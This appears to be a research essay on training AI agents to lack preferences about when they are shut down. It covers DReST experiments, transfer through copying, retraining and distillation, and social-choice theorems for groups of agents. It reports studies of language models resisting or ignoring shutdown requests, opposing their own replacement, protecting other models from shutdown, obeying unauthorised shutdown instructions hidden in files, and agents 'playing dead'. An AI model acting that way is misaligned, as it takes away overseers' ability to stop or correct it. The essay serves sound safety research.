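The later experiments also tested Neutrality, which DReST does not train directly. In one prompt, a model writing a speech has a 60% chance of being shut down early, which would make the speech worth 4 points, and a 40% chance of being shut down late, which would make it worth 9. The model can cut the chance of early shutdown to 30%, but the speech will then be worth 3 points if shutdown is early and 8 if it is late. Interfering raises the expected score from 6 to 6.5 but lowers the score whether shutdown comes early or late, so a neutral agent would never do it.

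DReST training cut Qwen's average probability of interfering from 0.62 to 0.30, and Llama's fell from 0.42 to 0.23. Before training, interfering was the most likely choice on 59% of prompts for Qwen and 53% for Llama. After training, that fell to less than 1% for each model. These are large changes, but a model that interferes with probability 0.30 is not yet neutral.

The two models also seem to have learned different rules. When interfering improved the score at every length, Qwen favoured it, as a neutral agent should. Llama still tended to avoid it, as if it had learned to leave the shutdown time alone. A developer who looked only at the main test could mistake Llama's rule for Neutrality. The two rules might not survive equally well in a successor.

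### Exact copies in new settings

An exact copy has the same parameters as the original, so it gives the same probabilities for the same input. Thornley's argument that copies of a neutral agent will be neutral is based on this. But the copy must be complete. These language models were trained with LoRA, which stores what a model learns in small matrices added to the original network. A copy of the network without those matrices would lack the preference gap.

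A complete copy may still behave differently in a new job, with different instructions and tools. In *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) studied when an agent that shuts down in one setting will also do so in a similar one. They prove a limit on how fast the probability of shutting down can fall as the setting changes, for a fixed model, such as a language model, whose output changes only gradually as its input changes. This supports Thornley's argument when copies do nearly the same work, but a small change in a prompt's wording can greatly change the task.

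*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the setting can matter. The researchers cut off a recording of an AI agent partway through its work, insert a request to shut down, and give the recording to a model to see what it does next. The model can stop, postpone, refuse or ask for a check of the request's digital signature. Issuing another command for the task also counts as non-compliance.

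The study tested seven models on 50 tasks from each of three collections. SWE-bench Verified contains software repairs, Terminal-Bench 2 contains command-line tasks, and SWE-chat contains recordings of real developers working with an AI agent. With six versions of the request and ten positions in each recording, this gave 63,000 tests. The study also included a smaller set of tests in which the model could not check the signature. The table gives the percentage of responses that did not comply.

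| Model | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat | SWE-bench, no signature check | Terminal-Bench, no signature check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9 | 11.7 | 6.1 | 8.7 | 47.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 8.5 | 1.7 | 16.0 | 6.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3 | 3.9 | 1.8 | 11.0 | 29.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0 | 6.7 | 4.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.0 | 7.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 3.7 |
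| Fable 5 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0 | 3.7 | 23.0 |

Fable 5 complied with every request on Terminal-Bench when it could check signatures, but failed to comply with almost a quarter of them when it could not. That may be sensible caution. When the researchers hid unauthorised shutdown requests in files the models read during their tasks, Fable 5 obeyed one of 32, while Gemini obeyed 26.

A separate model classified the reasons agents gave for not complying. On Terminal-Bench, agents called the request suspicious in 39% of non-compliant responses and put the task first in 22%. On SWE-bench, they gave no reason in 52% and said the work was nearly finished in 14%. Doubts about who sent the request cannot explain all of the non-compliance, because on SWE-chat 61% of non-compliant responses came after the check had confirmed the signature.

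Thorstad discusses another case in which instructions made a large difference. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply.

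None of these experiments involved models with a trained preference gap. They also tested what models do once a shutdown is coming, whereas Neutrality mostly concerns what an agent will give up to change the chance of shutdown. But they are a reason not to assume that a copy with different instructions will treat shutdown as the original did.

### Further training

Thornley answered the worry about stealing by saying that people can retrain an agent that lets them shut it down. Retraining could also remove the gap. In the language model experiments, a single training pass over 2,048 prompts reduced Qwen's average probability of choosing the long run from 0.995 to 0.487. A similar amount of training in the other direction might well reverse that change.

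A simple calculation shows why ordinary rewards would push that way. Suppose later training gives a reward of 7 for the best short run and 10 for the best long run, and p is the probability that the model chooses the long one. The expected reward is 7 + 3p. A basic policy-gradient method raises the model's score for the long run (its logit) in proportion to

3p(1 − p)

The pressure is greatest when p is 0.5, the value for a perfectly neutral model. It is about fifty times stronger at p = 0.487 than at p = 0.995. The gridworld agents trained with an ordinary reward ended up with a neutrality score of zero, which fits this prediction.

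Developers could avoid this by using DReST whenever later training lets the model affect its run length. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* proposes a similar approach, in which companies would take the training environments they already planned to use, give agents clear ways to stop early or ask for more time, and reward them with DReST. Training that gives the model no choice of length would not act on the gap directly, but it could still weaken the gap as a side effect, and nobody seems to have measured how much.

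Another theorem by Gunter and colleagues still applies when the agent itself changes. Suppose that in one environment every policy whose reward is within ε of the best possible shuts down in fewer than N steps on average. Then in a sufficiently similar environment, every policy within ε/2 of the best possible shuts down in fewer than N + 1 steps. The theorem therefore covers a retrained agent that remains close to optimal for nearly the same rewards.

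The theorem excludes agents that "play dead" by moving to a state that closely resembles shutdown but that they can leave. Adding such a state can be an arbitrarily small change to the environment, yet it can produce an agent that never shuts down. Gunter and colleagues also mention that designers could count a shutdown as safe only if the agent has created no remote subagents, though they admit this may be hard to define in practice.

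The result helps only a little with preference gaps. It assumes that nearly every good policy already shuts down soon, and it limits the average time until shutdown. An agent could lose its gap and start making sacrifices to delay shutdown by a few steps without exceeding that limit. The theorem also doesn't cover retraining with substantially different rewards, although changing the rewards is often the reason for retraining a model.

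### Distillation

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pick up another model's preferences from data that seems unrelated to them, an effect they called subliminal learning. In the set-up, as *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes it, a "teacher" model with a trait such as an obsession with cats continues lists of numbers, and a "student" model trained on the results sometimes becomes fond of cats too. The original experiments showed the effect in GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 models and Qwen2.5-7B. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) reports that an owl-loving teacher also passed on its preference, and *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) lists misaligned behaviour among the traits that passed to students.

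Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on the teacher and student starting from the same parameters. In simplified form, suppose that training changed the teacher's parameters by a small amount Δ. Its outputs on any set of inputs then change by about JΔ, where the matrix J records how sensitive those outputs are to each parameter. If the student takes one small step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its own parameters change by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the size of the step. The overlap between the two changes is

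Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher's change, even if the inputs are just numbers. A student with different starting parameters has a different J, so the argument doesn't apply to it.

Later studies disagree about whether a shared starting point is necessary for transfer. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. For example, Qwen students of an OLMo teacher that preferred dogs chose dogs 5.2% of the time, down from 10.1% before training. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find transfer between different models, but it was usually much weaker. They trained small Pythia models on number lists from teachers that preferred a particular animal, and compared them with control students whose teachers had no such preference.

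| What teacher and student shared | Students that beat every control | Typical gain among those students (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 |
| Initial weights but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

Transfer between models was more reliable when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word or word fragment than when they learned from text the teacher had written. When students learned from these probabilities, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. Tang and colleagues also found transfer when they updated all of a student's parameters, which is evidence that the effect is not an artefact of LoRA. However, *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes the effect as apparently brittle and reports that its strength varies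 substantially from trait to trait.

Tang and colleagues tested preferences for animals, trees and colours, and none of these studies tested a preference gap. A gap may be harder to pass on than a preference for owls, which makes one answer more likely. To inherit a gap, the student must keep choosing at random between two answers even when one of them improves.

The way developers collect the teacher's outputs could also destroy the gap. Suppose a neutral teacher chooses the short run with probability 0.51 and the long run with probability 0.49. If developers always record its most likely answer, every choice in the student's training data will be the short run. If they keep only the highest-scoring answers, most of the choices will be the long run. Training on the teacher's full probabilities would avoid both problems.

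Records of ordinary work may also fail to show the teacher's preference gaps. A student could copy every recorded choice correctly and still resist shutdown when it got the opportunity. Developers would need to include examples in which the teacher chooses between running for different lengths of time or declines to give something up for a later shutdown.

Testing how strongly a teacher model holds a preference would not reveal how much of it the model will pass on to its students. Tang and colleagues trained teachers to prefer bears using invented documents. When the statements about bears came at the start of each document instead of the end, the teachers' preference was about as strong, but their students acquired much less of it.

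### New models and their predecessors

A new model that learns nothing from the old one can't inherit its preference gap, so developers would have to train the gap in again. Before DReST training, Qwen chose the longer run with average probability 0.995 and Llama with 0.789, so a new model may well start with a preference for running longer. Encouragingly, the training was short and worked on both models.

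The old model may also influence whether the new one replaces it. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) asked 23 models to decide whether a slightly better system should replace the current one. Each model considered the same figures twice, once as the current system and once as the candidate. In more than 40% of cases, thirteen models opposed the replacement as the current system but supported it as the candidate. Across all 23 models, the rate ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4.

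The models may just have been arguing for whichever side the prompt gave them, so these figures are weak evidence of a wish to survive. Still, the bias fell when the prompt described the successor as a continuation of the current model and rose when it described the two as competitors. If trained agents respond the same way, they could treat a successor differently depending on how people describe it.

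### Protecting other models

Neutrality concerns an agent's own shutdown, so a neutral agent can have good reason to keep another agent running, as the example of the copy and the original showed. Yujin Potter and colleagues reported in 2026 that language models sometimes interfere with the shutdown of other models, and do so more often when they have worked well with them. An independent replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, found the same pattern in five models, although some rates differed considerably from the original ones.

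The replication also replaced the other AI agent with a human employee who was at risk of being fired. The four models tested this way protected the human about as much as the AI, which suggests that the behaviour does not come from a special loyalty to other AIs. Training a model to have no preference about its own run length might therefore leave the behaviour unchanged, because a model can protect a colleague without having such a preference.

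Further training did not remove the behaviour in OLMo-3-7B, the only model family tested for this in the replication. The combined rates across four kinds of interference were 16.3%, 17.5% and 15.1% at three successive stages of training. However, one kind became less common and another more common, so a developer who tracked only the first would have thought that training had solved the problem.

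### What a direct test would measure

A direct test could start with two versions of the same model, one trained with DReST and one not. Researchers would make a successor from each in the same way and compare the two successors. Without this comparison, they could not tell whether the DReST-trained model's successor had inherited its behaviour or would have behaved that way anyway.

One way to test whether a preference gap survives further training is to measure how often the model gives something up to delay shutdown. Qwen did so with probability 0.62 before DReST and 0.30 after it, a difference of 0.32. Suppose both versions are trained further, and their successors do so with probabilities 0.60 and 0.44. The difference is then 0.16, so half of the effect has survived.

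A successor that answered at random would get a perfect neutrality score, so that score alone would not be enough to show that the successor still has the preferences it should. The usefulness score might not reveal the problem either. In one of the training prompts, short runs score 7 or 6 and long runs score 10 or 8. Choosing among the four at random gives a usefulness score of about 0.91, not far below the 0.944 that Llama achieved before training. Researchers should therefore check directly that the successor still prefers 7 to 6 and 10 to 8.

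They should also apply the small-improvement test to pairs of one short run and one long run, to check that the successor has a gap and not a tie. The extra tests that separated Qwen's rule from Llama's would show whether the successor had learned to ignore the odds of shutdown or only to avoid changing the shutdown time.

ShutdownMod could extend the comparison to realistic work, since it can give the same recording to the old model and the new one. Researchers would need to add choices in which the successor can give something up to prevent a shutdown request, protect another agent or build a delegate that resists shutdown. They should also repeat the test over several generations, because if each round of distillation preserved 80% of the effect, about a third would remain after five rounds.

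## How Pareto conditions keep or erase gaps in a group

Agents can also act together, for example when several work from one shared plan or when a developer combines the values of several models into a single reward. The group then chooses as if it had its own preferences, which may or may not have gaps where its members' preferences do.

Economists have studied how to derive a group's preferences from its members' since at least the 1950s, usually with citizens as the members and a government as the group. Their most common requirement is the Pareto condition, under which the group weakly prefers one option to another if every member does. This does little to preserve gaps. When every member has a gap between two runs, no member weakly prefers either one, so the condition does not apply and the group can rank the runs in any order.

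### From Harsanyi's theorem to utility sets

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about groups in which the members, and the group itself, all have complete preferences and maximise expected utility. Let u₁ to uₙ be the members' utility functions and u₀ the group's. Pareto then holds if and only if

u₀ = θ₁u₁ + … + θₙuₙ + γ, where no θ is negative

The θs are the members' weights, and γ is a constant that does not affect choices, so the group maximises a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

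The paperclip agents, whose utility functions give s1, s2, l1 and l2 the values (0, 1, c, 1 + c), are a simple example of this. If one complete member has c = −1 and another has c = 2, equal weights give a group with c = 0.5. In general, the group's c is a weighted average of its members', as long as the weights apply to utilities scaled so that one paperclip counts as 1 for every member.

Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, extended the theorem to members and groups with utility sets. Pareto holds if and only if every function in the group's set is a weighted sum of one function from each member's set. The weights and the members' functions can differ for each function in the group's set. The result needs a technical condition, which holds if a finite number of functions generate each member's set. The paperclip agent meets it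 because mixing the functions with c = −2 and c = 2 produces all the others.

The theorem limits which functions the group's set may contain, but a set with a single function can satisfy it. As Danan and colleagues point out, a group can therefore have complete preferences even if every member has gaps. The group only has to select one function from each member's set and one list of weights.

A group can also have gaps when none of its members do. If two members have complete preferences, one with c = −1 and the other with c = 2, the group's set could contain the weighted average for every possible weighting, so that c ranges from −1 to 2. Because this leaves open how much each member counts, the group would have a gap between l1 and s1, which its members rank in opposite orders. Harsanyi assumed that the group's preferences were complete, but McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2017), in *Aggregation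 for general populations without continuity or completeness*, doubt that they need to be, even when every member's preferences are.

For shutdown, the worrying case is a group that has complete preferences although its members have gaps. Suppose two identical paperclip agents, each with c between −2 and 2, form a group with c = 2. This group prefers both long runs to both short ones. It resists shutdown in Thornley's example, where an agent that resists gives up one paperclip but makes the long run nine times as likely. The group still satisfies Pareto because both members have a gap between every short run and every long one.

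A stricter Pareto condition would help only slightly. Requiring the group to share its members' strict preferences too would exclude c = 2, because a function on the edge of a utility set can fail to represent some of those preferences. But it would not exclude c = 1.9, which also ranks both long runs above both short ones and leads the group to resist.

### Pareto* and Pareto Incomparability

Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, start from a kind of agreement that Pareto does not cover. Suppose some people prefer policy A to policy B and everyone else finds the two impossible to compare. Pareto does not apply because not everyone weakly prefers A, but they all agree in not weakly preferring B to A. The condition Pareto* requires that if no member weakly prefers one option to another, the group does not either.

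Pareto* preserves any gap that all the members share. If every member has a gap between X and Y, no member weakly prefers either option to the other, so the group doesn't either, and it therefore has a gap between them too. Kurata and Nakamura use the name Pareto Incomparability for the weaker requirement that the group have a gap between two options whenever every member does.

Their main theorem is that a group satisfies Pareto* if and only if, for every possible choice of one utility function from each member's set, the group's set contains a weighted sum of the chosen functions.

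Pareto therefore keeps the group's set from becoming too large by excluding any function that is not a weighted sum of the members' functions. Pareto* requires the group to use every combination of the members' functions, which prevents the set from becoming so small that gaps are erased.

The theorem assumes that the members have a no-conflict pair, meaning two outcomes that every function in every member's set ranks in the same strict order. The paperclip agents have one, since they all rank s2 above s1. Without this assumption, a group could consist of two members with exactly opposite utility functions. For any options X and Y, at least one of them would weakly prefer X to Y, so Pareto* would never apply, and the group's preferences could be unrelated to either member's.

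To prove one direction, suppose no member weakly prefers X to Y. Each member then has at least one function that rates Y above X. The group's set contains a weighted sum of one such function from each member. This sum also rates Y above X, so the group does not weakly prefer X to Y.

For the other direction, Kurata and Nakamura suppose that the group's set contains no weighted sum of the functions in some particular combination. The weighted sums of those functions form a cone, and so do the positive multiples of the group's functions. Because the two cones do not overlap, a geometric separation result gives a number for each outcome. Multiplying each outcome's utility by its number and adding the products gives a positive total for every function in the combination and a zero or negative total for every function in the group's set.

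The numbers are not yet probabilities, since some may be negative and they need not add up to 1. Kurata and Nakamura put every utility function on a scale where its values sum to zero. They can then add the same amount to each number without changing the totals, and rescale the numbers to get a lottery. They compare this lottery with one that makes every outcome equally likely. Each member has a function that rates the constructed lottery higher, so no member weakly prefers the equal-chance lottery. But every function in the group's set rates the equal-chance lottery at least as high, so the group weakly prefers it, which violates Pareto*.

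Two useful results follow from the theorem, which Kurata and Nakamura state as a corollary:

- Under Pareto*, if every member's set contains the same function, up to a change of scale, the group's set contains it too.
- Under Pareto and Pareto* together, if all the members have the same utility set, the group has that set as well.

The two identical paperclip agents illustrate both. Each has a function for every value of c from −2 to 2, so the group's set must contain all of these functions. Pareto excludes values outside this range. The group therefore has exactly its members' preferences, including all four gaps between short and long runs. The group with c = 2 fails because it weakly prefers l1 to s1, although neither member does.

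If all members had the same preferences, Pareto and Pareto Incomparability would be enough to give the group those preferences too. For any two options, the members would either all rank them the same way or all have a gap. Pareto makes the group follow their rankings, and Pareto Incomparability makes it keep their gaps.

Pareto Incomparability's requirements for the group's utility set are harder to characterize, but Kurata and Nakamura's Proposition 2 gives a partial answer. For any two functions uᵢ and vᵢ chosen from each member's set, the group's set must contain a function equal to a weighted sum of the u functions minus a separately weighted sum of the v functions, where all the weights are non-negative and at least one is positive.

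The proposition covers only combinations in which all these functions, together with a constant, are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the rest. This requires at least 2n + 1 outcomes for n members, or five for two members. The paperclip example has only four runs. Adding more would not make the functions independent, because functions that differ only in c depend on just two quantities, the number of paperclips and the length of the run.

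The converse of the proposition is also false. In the paperclip example, a group with c = 2 has none of its members' gaps, yet it meets the proposition's requirement automatically because no combination is covered. A developer therefore could not use the proposition to check that a group had kept its members' gaps, but could use the theorem about Pareto*.

### Members with different gaps

Agents in real groups will often have different gaps, perhaps because they come from different developers. For paperclip agents whose ranges of c overlap, Kurata and Nakamura's theorem reduces to the rule that the group's range must include the overlap. Adding members can shrink the overlap but not widen it. If one agent's c ranges from −2 to 2 and another's from −0.5 to 0.5, the group is allowed to use just the narrower range. If it does, only two of the four gaps survive, the one between s1 and l1 and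 the one between s2 and l2.

A complete member shrinks the overlap to a single point. If the paperclip agent with c between −2 and 2 joins a complete agent with c = 1.5, Pareto Incomparability has no effect, because no pair of options is a gap for both members.

Pareto* still applies, but here it favours the complete agent. Neither member weakly prefers s1 to l1, so the group must not either. It can have a gap between them or prefer l1. The group can therefore adopt c = 1.5 as its only value and satisfy both Pareto and Pareto*. With that value, it prefers both long runs to both short ones and resists shutdown in Thornley's example.

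This is also the only complete group that Pareto* allows. If we choose the function with c = 1.5 from both members, every weighted sum of the two has c = 1.5, so the group's set must contain a function with c = 1.5. Pareto* therefore excludes a complete group with c = 0, even though it would be closer to neutral. For every other choice from the first agent's set, the group with c = 1.5 meets the theorem's requirement by giving that agent a weight of zero.

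The group preserves gaps better if it must use the same weights for every combination. Let w be the weight on the complete agent and 1 − w the weight on the agent with gaps. The group's c then ranges from −2 + 3.5w to 2 − 0.5w. The table below, a worked illustration and not a published result, shows how the gaps close as w rises.

| Weight on the complete agent | Range of the group's c | Gaps between short and long runs |
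|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 to 2 | all four |
| 0.25 | −1.125 to 1.875 | all four |
| 0.5 | −0.25 to 1.75 | s1 and l1, s2 and l2, s2 and l1 |
| 0.75 | 0.625 to 1.625 | s2 and l1 |
| 0.9 | 1.15 to 1.55 | none |

The s1–l2 gap closes when w reaches 2/7. The s1–l1 and s2–l2 gaps, each between runs with the same number of paperclips in their first step, close at 4/7, and the s2–l1 gap closes at 6/7. In a group of ten equally weighted agents, three complete agents would therefore be enough to close the first gap, six the next two, and nine the last.

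Some gaps between lotteries remain as long as w is below 1. In Thornley's example, the group still has a gap between resisting and allowing shutdown at w = 0.9, because some of its functions rank resisting higher and others rank allowing shutdown higher. This gap closes at w = 13/14, and the group then prefers to resist.

These thresholds depend heavily on how much the complete agent wants to keep running. If it valued a long run as much as ten extra paperclips (c = 10), the gaps would close at weights of 1/12, 1/6 and 1/4. One such agent among ten equally weighted members would close the gap between s1 and l2.

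The thresholds also depend on the first agent's gaps being limited. Under fixed weights, the group's c is (1 − w)c + 1.5w, where c is the first agent's. If the first agent's c ranges without limit, as the shutdown proposal requires, so does the group's for any w below 1. A group of one agent with unlimited gaps and a thousand with complete preferences would still have a gap between every short run and every long run.

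This is a strong reason to train agents to have unlimited gaps, but it depends on the weights being fixed. Pareto and Pareto* would still allow the group to adopt c = 1.5 and ignore the agent with gaps. Danan and colleagues show that Pareto does not guarantee fixed weights. In one of their examples, a group weights two members 3/4 and 1/4 when it uses one of the second member's functions, and 1/4 and 3/4 when it uses another.

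### When only one member has a view

McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2019) prove a more general theorem in *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness*. The group can have infinitely many members, such as an endless series of generations, and members can treat some goods as infinitely more important than others. The theorem still requires Independence, the axiom about mixing lotteries that all utility sets obey.

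Ordinary numbers cannot represent all such preferences, so the theorem gives each option a value in a partially ordered vector space. In simple cases, we can think of this value as a list of numbers, with a rule that ranks some lists and leaves others unranked. In one of McCarthy and colleagues' examples, a person has a gap between a unit of fame and a unit of love but prefers two units of either to one of the other, and money only breaks ties. For the paperclip agent, the list could contain the expected number of paperclips and the probability of a long run.

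The theorem uses four conditions. Three are familiar: the group shares any indifference that all its members have, it satisfies Pareto, and it strictly prefers X to Y if every member weakly prefers X to Y and at least one strictly prefers X. The fourth is that if one member has a gap between X and Y and every other member weakly prefers X to Y, the group must not weakly prefer Y to X.

If all four conditions hold, there is a common scale on which the value of any option to the group is the sum of its values to the members. In an infinite group, the sum may not make sense, so a more general linear operation replaces it. The result resembles Harsanyi's, except that values on the scale may be impossible to rank.

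The fourth condition is the most useful one for preference gaps. It implies that if one member has a gap between two options and all the others are indifferent, the group has a gap too. Pareto and Pareto* do not guarantee this. An indifferent member weakly prefers each option to the other, so Pareto* does not apply to that pair.

This matters for agents that divide up their work. In an invented example, one agent makes paperclips and has the usual gaps, while a complete agent cares only about whether somebody files a report. Suppose the group's utility functions are

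r + t·u, for every t from 0 to 1

where r is the second agent's utility function and u is the paperclip agent's function with c = 2. Every function in the set is a weighted sum of the members' functions, so the group satisfies Pareto. It also satisfies Pareto*, because the function with t = 0 counts as a weighted sum for every combination, with zero weight on the paperclip agent.

Now suppose the report gets filed whichever run takes place. The second agent is then indifferent among the four runs, while the first has gaps between short and long ones. Yet the group prefers l1 to s1, because l1 scores 2t more, and 2t is positive for every t except zero. The second agent has no interest in paperclips or shutdown, but its presence lets the group fill the first agent's gaps. The fourth condition of McCarthy and colleagues rules this out.

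It also rules out the complete group with c = 1.5. The complete agent in that group is indifferent between s2 for certain and a lottery that gives l1 with probability 2/3 and s1 otherwise, since both are worth 1 to it. The other agent has a gap between them, so the group must have one too. But the gap can be narrow. A group whose c ranged from 1.49 to 1.51 would satisfy all four conditions and Pareto*, and would still prefer both long runs to both short ones.

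### Combining views about runs or about actions

All these theorems assume Independence, which neutral agents violate. The theorems therefore apply to groups that combine their members' preferences over runs, and much less to groups that combine preferences over actions.

The difference can determine whether a group resists shutdown. Suppose a developer takes the utility sets of two neutral agents, selects the function with c = 2 from each, and builds a planner that maximises the expected sum. In Thornley's example, the planner resists shutdown, even though both agents, being neutral, prefer to allow it. If the group also had to satisfy Pareto for actions, it would have to weakly prefer allowing shutdown.

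A group that shared all its neutral members' strict preferences between actions would violate Independence as they do, so no utility set could represent it. Such a group would be harder to analyse but might be safer. Neutral agents can agree about an action even when they have a preference gap between the runs it might lead to. A developer who combines only their values for runs loses that agreement.

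Pareto for actions is less useful when one member is not neutral. In Thornley's example, the complete agent with c = 1.5 and a neutral agent disagree, so Pareto does not determine what the group does.

### Why a group would satisfy Pareto*

In an earlier paper, *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, Kurata and Nakamura (2025) argue that a group should pay attention when its members withhold judgement, because ignoring this would discard information. Many people abstain in elections because they lack confidence in their comparison of the candidates, and their abstention is evidence that they have some reason for not ranking one above the other.

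This argument is less persuasive for a gap that developers deliberately trained into an agent. Such an agent has no preference between earlier and later shutdown because of how its developers rewarded it, so its gap may not be evidence of which run is better. The group should still keep the gap, but because the developers wanted it there.

Kurata and Nakamura also raise an objection to their own condition. Members can have conflicting reasons for agreeing that X is not weakly better than Y, so their agreement may be superficial. Economists call this spurious unanimity, and it is a serious problem when the gaps come from uncertain beliefs. It is less of a worry for gaps about shutdown, since developers mainly want the group not to give anything up for a later shutdown, whatever its members' reasons.

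A developer might also end up with Pareto* by writing one general rule for combining agents. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2012), in *Aggregating sets of von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities*, study rules that take any list of members' utility sets and return a utility set for the group. One requirement is independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means the group's utilities for two options may depend only on the members' utilities for those two options.

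This requirement makes it difficult for a rule to select only certain utility functions from a member's set. Suppose a rule always selected the function that gave l1 the highest utility. If an agent's utilities for l1 changed, the rule could select a different function and so change how the group ranked s2 and l2, even if the agent's utilities for s2 and l2 had stayed the same. Danan and colleagues (2015) report that independence of irrelevant alternatives lets the weights be chosen separately from the functions, but also forces the group to use every combination of its members' functions. A group that does this satisfies Pareto*.

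Developers could easily avoid this result, though. A rule designed for one team need not work for every possible team, and it can select whichever functions make the group most decisive. Even a general rule might give no weight to the agents with gaps. Danan and colleagues leave open whether some weaker condition would let a group select from its members' functions, and so reduce its gaps, while keeping the weights separate. If such a condition exists, a developer could adopt a reasonable rule that closes gaps.

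A developer who wants to keep the gaps could instead build the requirement in directly, most simply by fixing a positive weight for every agent and including every weighted combination of their utility functions in the group's set. This guarantees both Pareto and Pareto*. As the paperclip example shows, it also keeps every gap between short and long runs if at least one member's gaps are unlimited, but it may not if every member's gaps are limited. The group would have to compare runs using the whole set, because a planner that averaged the functions into one would have no gaps.

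Groups of language models can reach a joint decision just by interacting, without an explicit rule, and some experiments suggest that a lack of preference is fragile in this setting. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), agents interacted repeatedly until they settled on a shared convention. Agents that seemed unbiased at their first interaction could still form groups that favoured a particular convention.

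The effect varies between models. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), groups of 24 agents chose between pairs of words. When tested alone, the GPT and Qwen agents were closer to neutral than the Phi and Llama agents. GPT groups developed only mild biases, but the biases of Qwen groups varied widely between word pairs. Llama groups almost always converged on the same word for a given pair. Some groups settled on the word their members had initially disfavoured.

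Under Thornley's behavioural definition, a group that predictably settles on one word prefers it. These groups can therefore acquire preferences that their members lacked at the start. But the results do not show that the groups violated Pareto*. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) explains that the prompt encouraged agents to match each other's choices. The bias appeared as the agents built up memories of earlier interactions, so by the time a group settled on a word, its members may have come to prefer it too. The experiments also did not test whether the agents' original lack of preference was a gap or a tie.

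Changes of this kind would be a problem for shutdown even if the group satisfied Pareto* at every moment, because Pareto* protects only the gaps that members still have. Developers could check for such changes by offering agents a choice between earlier and later shutdown, first alone and then as a group, and then testing each member alone again with its memory intact. If the members still had their gaps but the group did not, the problem would be how the group combined their preferences. If the members had lost their gaps too, combining their preferences differently would not restore them.

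## When gaps come from uncertain beliefs: an impossibility result

The paperclip agents' gaps come from their values, since they know how many paperclips each run contains and how long it lasts but still don't rank the runs. An agent can also fail to rank two options because it does not know which will turn out better, and gaps of this kind are much harder for a group to keep. Under Pareto*, a group may have to ignore the tastes of all but one of its members, even if every member holds the same beliefs.

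### Bewley's model

Truman Bewley, in *Knightian Decision Theory*, proposed the standard model of such gaps in 1986. The agent has one utility function, u, and a set P of probability distributions that it considers plausible. The rule is:

The agent weakly prefers X to Y if and only if Eₚ[u(X)] ≥ Eₚ[u(Y)] for every p in P

If P contains a single distribution, this is ordinary expected utility. If it contains several, the agent has a gap whenever X has higher expected utility under one distribution and Y has higher expected utility under another.

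In an example by Kurata and Nakamura, a politician named Ann compares the status quo, worth 0 to her, with a reform that will give her 30 in state A and −70 in state B. If p is the probability of state A, the reform is worth 100p − 70. Ann thinks p could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8, so the reform could be worth anything from −50 to 10, and she has a gap. The gap passes the small-improvement test because adding 5 to both payoffs moves the range to −45 to 15, which still includes 0.

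Bewley adds an inertia assumption, under which an agent leaves the status quo only for something it prefers, so Ann would keep it. Without this assumption, according to *Knightian Uncertainty and Expected Utility Theory* (2000), a person with such gaps could make a series of inconsistent choices.

A utility set instead has many utility functions and one probability distribution. Ok, Ortoleva and Riella (2012), in *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty*, call this indecisiveness in tastes, and they call the case with many probability distributions and one utility function indecisiveness in beliefs. Evidence can close a gap that comes from uncertain beliefs. If Ann found out that p was 0.8, she would prefer the reform. But the paperclip agent already knows everything relevant about its runs, so no evidence would close its gaps.

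### Pareto and overlapping beliefs

Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Social Decisions*, studied what Pareto requires of a group whose members have Bewley preferences. In their example, the European Commission is evaluating a climate policy. The French government thinks that the chance of 4°C of warming under the policy is between 10% and 50%, and the British government thinks it is between 40% and 60%. Their first theorem shows that Pareto holds if and only if the group's utility function is a weighted sum of its members' and

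P₀ ⊆ the intersection of Pᵢ over all members i with positive weight

where P₀ is the group's set of distributions and Pᵢ is member i's. If both governments count, the Commission must therefore use only probabilities between 40% and 50%.

To see why, suppose the Commission also used 20%, which Britain considers implausible. Imagine a project that affects only Britain and is worth 7 to it if the warming happens and −3 if not. The project is worth between 1 and 3 at the probabilities Britain considers plausible, so Britain prefers it to doing nothing. France is indifferent, so Pareto requires the Commission to weakly prefer the project. But at 20% the project is worth −1, so the Commission does not weakly prefer it. The argument depends on outcomes that matter to only one member, which the theorem assumes exist for every member.

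Pareto protects these gaps no better than it protects gaps in values. The Commission could settle on a probability of 45% and have complete preferences, although neither government has them. If the French range were 10% to 30%, the two ranges would not overlap, and the Commission would have to give one government no weight. A member who is certain of one exact probability either gets no weight or imposes that probability on the group.

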